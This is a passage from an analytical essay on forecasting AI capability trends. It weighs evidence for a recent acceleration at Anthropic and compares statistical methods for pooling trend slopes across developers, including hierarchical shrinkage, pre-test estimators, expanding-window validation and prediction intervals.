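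Later models contradict the June 2025 inflection point. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so the ceiling would be about 200 minutes. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, at 289 minutes on the original tasks. The interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone couldn't rule out a 200-minute ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, released the day after the paper appeared, has a horizon of 719 minutes on the revised tasks, more than three times the ceiling. The change of tasks can't explain this, because it raised Opus 4.5's horizon by only 11%.

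Exponential growth at METR's original rate also underpredicted Opus 4.6's time horizon. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on trend at 162 minutes, doubling every 196 days would have given about 213 minutes by the time Opus 4.6 came out.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as a product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each with its own sigmoid:

capability = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

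The estimated inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The paper's theorem shows that such a product can look exponential for a long time because one technology is still climbing as another levels off. Overall growth stops only after the last technology has passed its inflection point, so continued progress depends on whether another breakthrough arrives in time.

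This is a plausible account of how trends break, but the date for reasoning is very uncertain because it lay more than six months after the last data. METR notes that when a logistic curve is fitted only to its rising part, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. The public time horizons show no plateau so far, but they would be slow to show one because the measure becomes unreliable above 16 hours.

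### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, from public and internal benchmarks, so AECI points are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's ECI points. In section 2.3.6 of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanied the model), Anthropic used the AECI to look for an acceleration. The result depended very heavily on where Anthropic put the break in the trend.

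| Break at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

One high score at the end of the history produces most of this range. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend through Opus 4.6, or about five months of progress at that trend's rate of 13.6 points a year. The new slope would be 3.6 times the old one if those 5.8 points built up over the two months since Opus 4.6, and 2.2 times if they built up over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5.

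Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, did not continue the jump. Its system card put it only 1.0 point above the old trend. But because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, it didn't enter the frontier, so its return to the old trend could not count against the acceleration.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers whether Mythos Preview was a fluke, an effect of extra computing power, or Anthropic catching up. Outside analysts estimated that the model was on trend on the public ECI. However, a reader's reply to Todd points out that this estimate and the apparent jump both start from Anthropic's published AECI scores. Neither reading had been independently confirmed on the public index.

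Later system cards gave ratios smaller than 4.28 but based them on more models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports an estimate of at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a recent break comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate implies that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace.

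METR's overall judgement allows for a wider range than that interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also concludes that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

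METR's ratio is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR had scores, which outsiders lack, for three recent unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes these models, which finished training between July and October 2026. As Mowshowitz notes, someone who looks only at public models could still argue that there was a step at Mythos and no other change of pace.

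Unreleased models provide better evidence, but an estimate of acceleration needs to date them by the same rule as public models. Suppose a developer improves steadily by 14 points a year and releases each model three months after finishing it. An internal model finished a year after a public model's release is then 15 months of progress ahead of it, or 17.5 points. If a forecaster dates the public model by its release and the internal one by the end of its training, that gain appears to have taken only a year, which makes the slope 1.25 times the true rate.

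Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the plotted line as suddenly getting about twice as steep around October 2025. If METR chose that date because the line steepened there, its interval for the ratio is too narrow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

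METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers of the public version can't check this figure. The measured change in slope is therefore better supported than the explanation for it.

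### Looking for the same break in public scores

As a rough check, the table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 scores to compare the slope across each developer's record-setting models before and after the end of October 2025. Anthropic appears twice because its earlier slope depends on where its history starts. The last column gives the smallest change in slope that would be significant at the 5% level.

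| History | Slope before | Slope after | Change (standard error) | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from Claude 3 Opus | 13.2 | 18.5 | 5.3 (3.6) | 8.3 |
| Anthropic, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.2 | 18.5 | 10.2 (5.1) | 13.2 |
| OpenAI, from o1-mini | 12.6 | 18.6 | 6.0 (5.0) | 12.3 |

None of the changes is significant. The ratio for Anthropic is 1.4 with the longer history and 2.2 with the shorter one, so METR's caution about an unusually slow earlier period applies here too. With the longer history, the 95% interval for the change runs from −3.0 to 13.6 points a year. A 1.9-fold acceleration would be a change of about 11.9 points a year, so the public scores are compatible with both METR's estimate and no acceleration.

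OpenAI's slope rose about as much as Anthropic's. If only Anthropic had sped up, its later slope should be clearly higher than OpenAI's, yet the two are almost equal. This is only weak evidence that any recent acceleration is shared, because OpenAI's later slope comes from four models released within four and a half months.

The most recent public models are evidence against a speed-up. Between 9 June and 1 September 2026, no model in Epoch AI's table beat Claude Fable 5. By 1 September, the trend for reasoning models was 2.7 points above the record. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored about 2 points below the trend. A short pause like this is normal in a series of records, but it would be unusual if the public frontier were moving at twice its old speed.

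### Two different doublings

Epoch AI's ratio of 1.85 and METR's of 1.9 measure different events, although they are nearly equal. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, just before Epoch AI's break, so METR's old pace is roughly Epoch AI's new pace.

| Estimate | Whose models | When progress sped up | Ratio of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Industry frontier | April 2024 | 1.85 (1.3–3.1) |
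| Epoch AI, on METR's original series | Industry frontier | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Industry frontier, three measures | With reasoning models | 2 to 3 |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | Anthropic | November 2025 or February 2026 | 1.86 or 4.28 |
| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic, including internal models | October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |

If both accelerations are real and the two indices have similar units, Anthropic is now improving about 3.5 times (1.85 × 1.9) as fast as the industry frontier did before 2024. The evidence for the 2024 change is stronger because the change appears on several measures and in models from several companies. The evidence for the 2025 change comes from one company's index and from scores that only METR and Anthropic have seen in full.

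### A break shared by all developers

If developers share a break in their capability trends, they can still be compared with each other, but a single trend line can't be fitted across the periods before and after the break. The scores of individual companies suggest that the jump to reasoning models was shared, though the companies didn't all make it at the same time.

| Developer | Earlier non-reasoning model | Reasoning model | Gain (ECI points) |
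|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 7.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 8.8 |

At 6 points a year, ordinary progress would account for at most about 2 points of any of these gains. The gains are also similar in size, as we would expect if one technique had spread through the industry. Google DeepMind is a partial exception. Its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored only 1.0 point above its best earlier model, and the large gain came two months later.

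The steps took place over more than six months, so a single break date for all developers would misclassify some models. A break in September 2024 would group Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October version with reasoning models, and the later jump to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make Anthropic's slope look too steep. A dummy variable for reasoning models avoids this error. A forecaster can then pool the developers' reasoning models and leave out the earlier ones, as the worked example does for OpenAI and Anthropic.

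### A break confined to one developer

If Anthropic was the only company that sped up in late 2025, the bias from a common slope could be large. If OpenAI were still improving by 14 points a year and Anthropic were now improving by 28, an equally weighted common slope would be 21 points a year. After one year, the forecast for each company would be off by 7 points, which is half a year of OpenAI's progress.

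The cause of the acceleration affects whether it will stay confined to Anthropic. If it comes mostly from using AI in research, other developers with comparable models could speed up too. If it comes from a larger model or a method that only Anthropic has, Anthropic's slope could differ from other developers' for longer, or the difference could be a one-time jump. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report can't show whether OpenAI's pace has also changed.

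The public histories slightly favour a common slope, but METR's internal evidence gives a reason to doubt it. One reasonable approach is to forecast Anthropic's public models twice, once with the common slope and once with a faster slope specific to Anthropic. Doubling the common slope for every developer because of METR's report would apply evidence from one company to others the report didn't examine.

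### A break confined to mathematics and code

If progress sped up only on tasks whose answers are easy to check, pooling those benchmarks with others would distort the forecast, whichever developers it covers. Suppose progress on mathematics and coding benchmarks rises from 8 to 20 points a year and stays at 8 on everything else. An index that gives mathematics and coding 60% of the weight would rise by 15.2 points a year. Using that slope for the other subjects would overstate their progress by 7.2 points a year, or 14.4 points over two years.

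WeirdML and METR's judgement tasks are both consistent with this possibility, but neither establishes it. WeirdML is itself a coding test, so its steady trend suggests that conditions such as the number of attempts matter as well as the subject. Models are currently weaker on METR's judgement tasks, but they could still be improving quickly at them. Detecting an acceleration would require results from several generations of models.

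Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raised a related objection in November 2026. He argued from OpenAI's figures that gains on real work inside the company have been slower than gains on benchmarks. This is a good reason not to convert a rise in the ECI directly into a rise in useful work. Benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with clear marking rules, while much work depends on context, coordination and decisions about what to do next.

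The reply is that slower gains on workplace measures don't show that capability failed to accelerate. A workplace measure could double its growth rate and still grow half as fast as a benchmark index. A test for a break would compare the workplace measure's slope before and after the proposed date, as with the ECI. Workplace data also depend on how quickly people adopt new tools and which tasks they hand over, so they can lag behind changes in the models.

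Anthropic's workplace figures suggest the opposite of Naam's, but they are poor evidence. In informal polls, employees using its most capable internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates very little weight because staff had put little effort into their answers, and because faster work by individuals needn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Forecasting workplace effects requires a separate history of workplace results, measured the same way for successive models.

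## Between pooling and separating: partial pooling and forecast accuracy

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost certainly don't improve at exactly the same rate, so a test of equal slopes checks a hypothesis that few people believe. Forecasters need to know whether a common slope will predict the next models' scores better than separate slopes.

### When a false assumption improves a forecast

Giving Anthropic the common slope moves its estimate a fraction w of the way towards OpenAI's slope (w is 0.6 in the worked example). If d is the true difference between the slopes, the move adds a squared bias of w²d² and removes a variance of w²SE(d)². The common slope therefore has the lower mean squared error when

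|d| < SE(d)

This gives the break-even difference of 1.61 points a year. The fraction w cancels, so the break-even is the same for both developers. It is also the same for every forecast date, because a longer horizon increases the bias and the random error by the same factor.

In 1968, the economists Carlos Toro-Vizcarrondo and Dudley Wallace turned this condition into a test. Its null hypothesis is that the restricted estimate (here, the common slope) is at least as accurate as the unrestricted one. The test uses the usual F statistic, but its critical value allows for a true difference of one standard error instead of zero. With 1 and 15 degrees of freedom, that raises the 5% critical value from 4.54 to 8.4. The slope test gave an F of 0.76, so this test doesn't reject the common slope either.

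This is a better hypothesis to test, but with nineteen models the test still has little power. If the true difference were two standard errors, the squared bias from pooling would be four times the variance it removed, yet the test would allow pooling more than three-quarters of the time.

The 1968 criterion is strict when a forecaster imposes several restrictions at once, because the restricted fit must be at least as accurate for every combination of the coefficients. Wallace (1972), in *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression*, proposed criteria that require only a lower average squared distance from the truth.

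The same idea applies to the fitted values. Removing q coefficients reduces their estimation error, summed over all the models, by qσ², where σ² is the error variance. It also raises the RSS by qσ² through chance alone, so any further rise estimates the squared bias.

| Restriction | Saving | Rise in RSS | Estimated squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common slope | 2.6 | 2.0 | Below zero, so none detectable |
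| One line for both developers | 5.2 | 58.3 | 53.1 |

Fitting one line to both developers adds about ten times as much error as it removes, while sharing only the slope adds no detectable error. These figures assume that both developers have the same error variance. *Weaker MSE criteria and tests for linear restrictions in regression models* (1977) extends the tests to unequal variances, but only for large samples. Using a separate variance for each developer raises the break-even difference in slopes slightly, to 1.69 points a year.

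### The trouble with testing first

A common procedure is to test whether the slopes are equal, then use a common slope if the test doesn't reject equality and separate slopes if it does. Statisticians call the result a pre-test estimator. The table below compares it with always pooling and always separating. The values are for only the part of the mean squared error that depends on this choice, scaled to equal 1 for separate slopes, and assume the error variance is known.

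| True difference (points a year) | Separate slopes | Common slope | 5% test, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 3.2 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.44 |
| 4.8 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 1.95 |
| 6.4 | 1.00 | 16.00 | 1.21 |

Testing first is never the best of the three. It limits the damage from pooling when the slopes are very different, but it does badly when they differ moderately, because the test often misses moderate differences. At a true difference of 3.2 points a year, its error is almost two and a half times that of separate slopes.

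The procedure also makes forecasts change abruptly, because the test switches from a common slope to separate slopes when the estimated difference passes about 3.4 points a year. At that threshold, a tiny change in one score would move Anthropic's slope by about 2 points a year and its two-year forecast by about 4 points.

A third problem is overconfidence. After the test, forecasters usually report the standard error of whichever model they chose, as if they had never considered the other one. That standard error doesn't include the chance that the test led them to choose the wrong model.

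### Partial pooling

Partial pooling replaces the choice with a compromise that changes smoothly as the evidence changes. The usual version is a hierarchical model, which has one level for the scores and another for the developers:

score = aᵢ + bᵢt + e

bᵢ ~ Normal(β, σ_b²)

Each developer i has its own intercept aᵢ and slope bᵢ. The slopes vary around an average β with a standard deviation of σ_b, which describes how much developers really differ. Given σ_b, the partially pooled slope is

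wᵢ × (developer's own slope) + (1 − wᵢ) × (average slope)

wᵢ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + SEᵢ²)

where SEᵢ is the standard error of the developer's own slope. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. It is stronger for developers with short or noisy histories, and when developers differ little.

Suppose σ_b is 1 point a year. OpenAI's slope has a standard error of 0.80, so its weight is 1 / (1 + 0.64) = 0.61. Anthropic's standard error is 1.49 and its weight is 0.31. The average slope, which gives each developer a weight of 1 / (σ_b² + SEᵢ²), is 14.52. The partially pooled slopes are then

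OpenAI: 0.61 × 14.05 + 0.39 × 14.52 = 14.23

Anthropic: 0.31 × 15.45 + 0.69 × 14.52 = 14.81

Anthropic's slope moves by 0.64 points a year and OpenAI's by 0.18. If the assumed σ_b is right, Anthropic's standard error falls from 1.49 to 1.10 and OpenAI's from 0.80 to 0.75. The table gives the slopes for other values of σ_b, from full pooling to complete separation.

| Assumed σ_b (points a year) | OpenAI's slope | Anthropic's slope |
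|---|---|---|
| 0 (common slope) | 14.36 | 14.36 |
| 0.5 | 14.32 | 14.52 |
| 1 | 14.23 | 14.81 |
| 2 | 14.13 | 15.17 |
| 5 | 14.07 | 15.39 |
| Infinite (separate slopes) | 14.05 | 15.45 |

(The common slope is 14.36 here instead of 14.61 because the calculation gives OpenAI's steadier scores more weight.)

With σ_b at 1, partial pooling keeps 41% of the estimated difference between the slopes. On the scale of the table for testing first, its error is 0.17 if the slopes are equal, 0.52 if they differ by one standard error and 1.56 if they differ by two. It is more accurate than separate slopes up to a true difference of about 2.6 points a year, compared with 1.7 for the common slope. But at three standard errors its error is 3.3, worse than testing first, because a fixed σ_b shrinks the estimated difference by the same proportion however large it is.

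Partial pooling also gives a sensible starting point for a developer with too few models to fit a line. Thinking Machines would get the average slope of 14.5 points a year, with a standard error of about 1.4, and a level based on its own score.

### Estimating how much developers differ

The weak point is σ_b. The spread of the estimated slopes overstates the true spread, because estimation error also pushes the estimates apart. For two developers, subtracting this error gives

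σ_b² = (d̂² − SE(d)²) / 2 = (1.40² − 1.69²) / 2 = −0.45

where d̂ is the estimated difference between the slopes. A variance can't be negative, so the usual practice is to set it to zero, which means full pooling. That would be far too confident, because the 95% interval for σ_b runs from 0 to about 32 points a year.

The variance estimate would be poor even if each developer's slope were known exactly. With G developers, its standard error is √(2/(G − 1)) times the true variance, or 141% for two developers and 47% for ten.

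The empirical Bayes method (partial pooling with a spread estimated from the data) that Pesaran and colleagues use in their study of panel forecasts gives a different answer from the same two slopes. It takes the variance of the estimated slopes without subtracting estimation error, which makes σ_b 0.7 for OpenAI and Anthropic. With only two developers, the method cannot be extended to intercepts as well as slopes, because the 2 × 2 matrix it would have to invert has no inverse.

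A fully Bayesian model puts a prior on σ_b and averages over its plausible values. This better reflects the uncertainty about σ_b, but with only two developers the result depends mostly on the prior. Pesaran and colleagues found that the accuracy of one such model was highly sensitive to its priors even in simulations with many groups. A forecaster should therefore report results for several values of σ_b, as in the table above, and say which one the main forecast uses.

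The worked example assumes that σ_b is 1, so the difference between two developers' slopes has a standard deviation of 1.4 points a year. METR has evidence of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, but under this assumption an Anthropic slope of 28 against 14 for OpenAI would be a difference ten standard deviations from zero. A forecaster who considers that possible should use a larger σ_b, or a distribution that allows an occasional developer to be very different from the rest.

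### Evidence from economic forecasts

Economists have compared these approaches on panels, which are datasets that follow many groups over time. *Pooled estimators vs. their heterogeneous counterparts in the context of dynamic demand* (Baltagi and Griffin, 1997) compared forecasts of petrol demand one, five and ten years ahead. Pooled estimates predicted better than country-by-country ones at every horizon, even though tests overwhelmingly reject equal coefficients across countries. Estimating each country's coefficients separately added more error than ignoring the differences between countries. Several later studies by Baltagi and co-authors also found that pooled estimates predicted better on other panels.

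Pooling is riskier in a dynamic model, which uses a group's previous value as a predictor, than in a static one. Pesaran and Smith (1995), in *Estimating long-run relationships from dynamic heterogeneous panels*, show that if coefficients vary randomly between groups, pooling a static model still estimates their average without bias. In a dynamic model, however, pooled estimates can be highly misleading, even with unlimited data. Forcing the coefficients to be equal leaves part of each group's behaviour in the errors. Those errors persist over time, and the estimated effect of the previous value wrongly includes this persistence.

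The trend lines for OpenAI and Anthropic are static because the only predictor is the release date. A forecaster who added each developer's previous score as a predictor would face the dynamic problem. One compromise is to share only some coefficients. In *Pooled mean group estimation of dynamic heterogeneous panels*, Pesaran, Shin and Smith (1999) give all groups the same long-run coefficients but let short-run coefficients and error variances differ. Giving AI developers a common slope but separate intercepts and variances follows similar reasoning.

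Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann's study makes the broadest comparison, covering house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas and 187 components of US consumer price inflation. Each forecast used the latest 60 quarters or months of data. The table gives each method's average squared forecast error relative to separate estimation, and how often it was the worst of the eight methods in the study.

| Method | House prices: error | House prices: worst | Inflation: error | Inflation: worst |
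|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.00 | 57% | 1.00 | 44% |
| Pooled | 0.92 | 16% | 0.88 | 40% |
| Common slopes, separate intercepts | 0.94 | 25% | 0.88 | 17% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 0.3% | 0.89 | 0% |
| Weighted average of pooled and separate forecasts | 0.92 | 0% | 0.93 | 0% |

Pooling had the lowest average error for inflation, but it was the worst method for 40% of the price series. Empirical Bayes was almost as accurate on average, was never the worst, and beat separate estimation for 98% of the series. This matters when forecasting two particular companies, because a bad forecast for one won't be offset by good forecasts for hundreds of others.

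The authors also ran simulations with 100 groups to find out when each method is most accurate. With 20 observations per group and differences only in the intercepts, pooling cut the squared error by as much as 26%. With 100 observations per group and large differences in slopes, it raised the error by 57%. Empirical Bayes cut the error by 20% in the first case and by less than 1% in the second, and on average it never did worse than separate estimation.

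Pooling helped most in the simulations when the groups were similar and the predictors were far from their average values. The same was true of house prices, where pooling was 16% worse than separate estimation near the average. A trend forecast is always for a date outside the data. The standard error of Anthropic's own trend line is 0.6 points at its average release date, but 2.4 points a year after Claude Fable 5.

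Pesaran and colleagues also derive the best weight for averaging the two kinds of forecast. When the predictors don't depend on past errors, as with calendar dates, the weight on the separate forecast is

Δ / (Δ + V)

where Δ is the squared error from ignoring differences between groups and V is the squared error from estimating each group separately. This has the same form as the shrinkage weight. Two developers can't supply a good estimate of Δ, but a simple half-and-half average also did well in both applications. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it gives slopes of 14.2 and 14.9, close to the results with σ_b at 1.

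### Sharing errors instead of slopes

A forecaster can also estimate a separate slope for each group and pool only the forecast errors. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. Most of the histories had only 10 to 40 annual observations. Each technology had its own rate of improvement and its own volatility, K, the standard deviation of yearly changes in the logarithm of cost.

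Their forecast starts at the latest cost and continues at the average rate of the last m years. If yearly shocks are independent, the expected squared error h years ahead, in units of the estimated K², is

[(m − 1) / (m − 3)] × (h + h²/m)

The term h comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The term h²/m comes from error in the estimated rate, and the fraction in front allows for error in the estimated volatility. With five years of data, a five-year forecast has an expected squared error of 2 × (5 + 5) = 20, so the typical error is about 4.5 times K. With 16 years of data, the typical error falls to about 2.8 times K.

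Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the technology's own volatility, which put all the technologies on one scale. They could then check the formula against 6,391 forecasts made from past data, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if the shocks were independent.

To account for this, Farmer and Lafond added one parameter, shared by all the technologies, for how much of a shock carries over into the next year. The histories were too short to estimate it reliably for each technology. A value of 0.63 matched the forecast errors well, although the individual estimates averaged only 0.25. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 using those same errors, so part of the agreement results from that choice. They also dropped 13 technologies without statistically significant improvement, which probably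 made the remaining trends look more dependable.

The approach suits AI developers because it requires only that their scaled forecast errors behave alike, even if the developers improve at different rates. However, starting a forecast from the latest score would be risky, because a record such as Claude Fable 5's may be partly due to luck.

### Scaling laws with family effects

AI researchers also have statistical models that share some parameters across groups and let others vary. A scaling law predicts an AI model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. One family of models, such as the successive sizes of Meta's Llama, can perform very differently from another with the same training compute, so a single law for all families predicts poorly.

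The observational scaling laws that Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024 give each family its own line:

capability = a_f + b_f × log(training compute)

Here f is the family. A separate S-shaped curve, shared by all families, converts capability into a score on a particular task. Developers may therefore turn compute into capability at different rates, but two models with the same capability should perform similarly regardless of family.

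*Sloth* (2024) shares more parameters across model families. It models benchmark scores using a few underlying skills, each of which depends on model size and training data through slopes that are the same for every family. Only the intercept, which represents a family's efficiency, differs between families. Because *Sloth* estimates the slopes from all the families, it can predict how a large model will perform before anyone has trained it. The paper also uses the estimated skills to predict performance on coding and emotional-intelligence tasks, and the effect of extra compute when a model answers questions.

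These models now apply mainly to open-weight families because they need parameter counts, training data or compute, which the leading developers mostly no longer disclose. The capability indices of 2025 and 2026, such as the ECI, kept the shared curves but dropped compute as an input. They can therefore include closed models, but the forecaster must then choose how to pool developers when fitting the trend over time.

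### Expanding-window validation

Past forecasts provide a direct check on how much to pool. The procedure that Epoch AI used to compare curves in its study of acceleration is called expanding-window validation, and its steps are:

1. Choose the first training cutoff so that every curve has at least four or five data points. Epoch AI used June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for METR's time horizons, September 2024 for its mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML.
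2. Fit every curve to the data up to the cutoff.
3. Compare its predictions with later scores. Epoch AI did this for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months.
4. Add one observation to the training data and repeat.
5. Calculate the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, and rank the curves by it. Epoch AI chose the six-month horizon as its main measure in advance.
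6. Leave out one observation at a time (or a block of 10% for daily data) and rank the curves again. Epoch AI counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these checks.

Epoch AI averaged the errors both by release and by day, so a burst of releases wouldn't dominate the result. It describes the final step as an approximate check on the ranking, not a formal test.

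The same procedure can compare degrees of pooling. Once OpenAI and Anthropic each have at least four models, each new model's ECI score is predicted from all the models released before it. This gives ten predictions, from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5. The table shows the root mean square errors in ECI points.

| Treatment | OpenAI (5 models) | Anthropic (5 models) | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
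| Halfway between separate and common | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Common slope, separate intercepts | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| One line for both | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The common slope did best overall, and it still beats separate slopes if any one of the ten predictions is left out. Almost all of its advantage comes from the first five predictions, when Anthropic had only four or five earlier models. In those five, the error was 1.7 points with a common slope and 2.4 with separate slopes. In the last five, both errors were about 2.3. We would expect this pattern if pooling mainly helps short histories.

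A single line for both developers predicted Anthropic's models best, but probably by luck. OpenAI's higher scores raised the line, which brought it closer to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, two models that scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. The same line was far too low for most of OpenAI's models.

The September 2026 scores of earlier models draw on later results, so these are also not quite the forecasts someone could have made at the time.

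### Why overlapping tests count for less

Longer horizons are more useful to test, but their test windows overlap. If a forecaster checked all predictions within six months of each release, Claude Fable 5 would fall into six windows, and its one unusually high score would count against the same method six times. The training data overlap too, so one odd early score can affect every later forecast.

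The number of separate windows better shows how much evidence there is. Epoch AI's comparison on the ECI started in June 2024 and its report came out in April 2026, which leaves room for only three full, non-overlapping six-month windows. The ten predictions for OpenAI and Anthropic span little more than eight months, so they can hardly test six-month forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond had the same problem and handled it by simulation. They repeatedly generated artificial cost histories of the same lengths as the real ones and ran the whole forecasting procedure on them. The artificial forecasts overlapped in the same way as the real ones, so the spread of their average errors showed how much the real average error could vary by chance.

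To compare two degrees of pooling in this way, a forecaster would simulate scores for both developers at the real release dates, first with equal slopes and then with different ones. If a common slope often forecasts better by 0.4 points even when the simulated slopes differ substantially, the same advantage on the real data is weak evidence that the slopes are equal. A common slope may still be the better forecasting method for histories this short.

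### How much old data to keep

An expanding window never discards old data, which becomes a problem after a structural break. In a 2007 paper on choosing estimation windows, Pesaran and Timmermann showed that using only data from after the break isn't always best. Data from before the break add bias but reduce variance, so including some of them can lower the forecast error, especially when the break is small or recent.

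The break-even condition for two developers also applies to two periods. If the slopes before and after a break differ by less than the standard error of their difference, one slope for both periods is more accurate than two separate slopes. The slopes of non-reasoning and reasoning models are 5.9 standard errors apart, or 3.3 without GPT-4, so a forecaster estimating today's slope should leave out non-reasoning models.

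The possible speed-up in late 2025 is much less clear. Anthropic's slope depends heavily on where its history starts.

| First model in the history | Models | Slope (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 9 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 7 | 18.7 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 | 18.5 | 4.5 |

If the shortest history is unbiased, its mean squared error is 4.5². The longest history does better as long as its bias is less than

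√(4.5² − 1.5²) = 4.2 points a year

A modest acceleration would therefore not justify discarding the older models. But if Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled, as METR estimates, the bias could well exceed 4.2, and the shorter history would give better forecasts despite its noise.

Pesaran and Timmermann considered several ways to choose a window when the size and date of a break are uncertain. A forecaster can estimate the break and weigh the bias against the variance, or pick the window that would have predicted recent observations best. Both methods need more data after the break than AI developers have supplied. Averaging forecasts from several windows is more practical because it doesn't require a precise break date. For Anthropic, the equally weighted average of the slopes from the three histories above is 17.6 points a year.

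Farmer and Lafond found that errors in forecasting technology costs kept falling as they increased the window from 4 to 16 years, even though some of the technologies had clear breaks in their trends. But they averaged over dozens of technologies, most of which had no large break at any given time. When there is specific evidence of a recent change, as there is for Anthropic, that average is a weaker guide.

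## Producing the forecast and checking it against later models

A fitted line gives a forecast for any date. The usual range around that forecast, for a single line, is the prediction interval

ŷ ± q × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/S)

Here ŷ is the line's value on the forecast date t₀. As in the slope's standard error, s is the scatter, n is the number of models, t̄ is their average release date, and S is the spread of those dates. The multiplier q comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For a 90% interval and OpenAI's ten models, q is 1.86, but it would be 1.64 if the forecaster knew s exactly.

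Each term under the root is a source of error. The 1 is the scatter of the new model itself, 1/n is the uncertainty in the line's level, and the last term is the uncertainty in its slope. For an OpenAI model released on 1 January 2027, the formula gives

169.9 ± 1.86 × 1.28 × √(1 + 0.10 + 0.74) = 169.9 ± 3.2

More than half of this variance is the new model's own scatter, which pooling can't remove. A year later the slope term would be three times as large, and the range would be ±4.3.

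The formula assumes a straight-line trend with independent errors. It does not account for errors that all the scores share, or for the possibility that the true trend is curved, that it will break before the forecast date, or that Epoch AI will revise the index. The forecast also applies only to a model that sets a new record for its developer on that date, and there may not be one.

### Forecasts for 1 January 2027

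With a common slope, the developers' two values of S add up, s comes from the scatter around both parallel lines, and q has 16 degrees of freedom. For Anthropic that gives

167.0 ± 1.75 × 1.60 × √(1 + 0.11 + 0.29) = 167.0 ± 3.3

The table shows the results of the same calculation for each treatment of the nineteen scores, with 90% intervals. The partial-pooling row assumes that developers' slopes have a standard deviation of 1 point a year.

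| Treatment | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lines | 169.9 ± 3.2 | 168.0 ± 5.0 |
| Partial pooling | 170.1 ± 3.1 | 167.3 ± 4.5 |
| Common slope, separate intercepts | 170.6 ± 3.5 | 167.0 ± 3.3 |
| One line for both | 167.7 ± 4.9 | 167.7 ± 4.9 |

The treatments give central forecasts for Anthropic that are all within a point of each other, but they differ much more on which company will be ahead. If each company released a record-setting model on 1 January and their errors were independent, Anthropic's would have about a 28% chance of scoring higher under separate lines, 8% under a common slope and 50% under a single line.

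### When the narrower interval is earned

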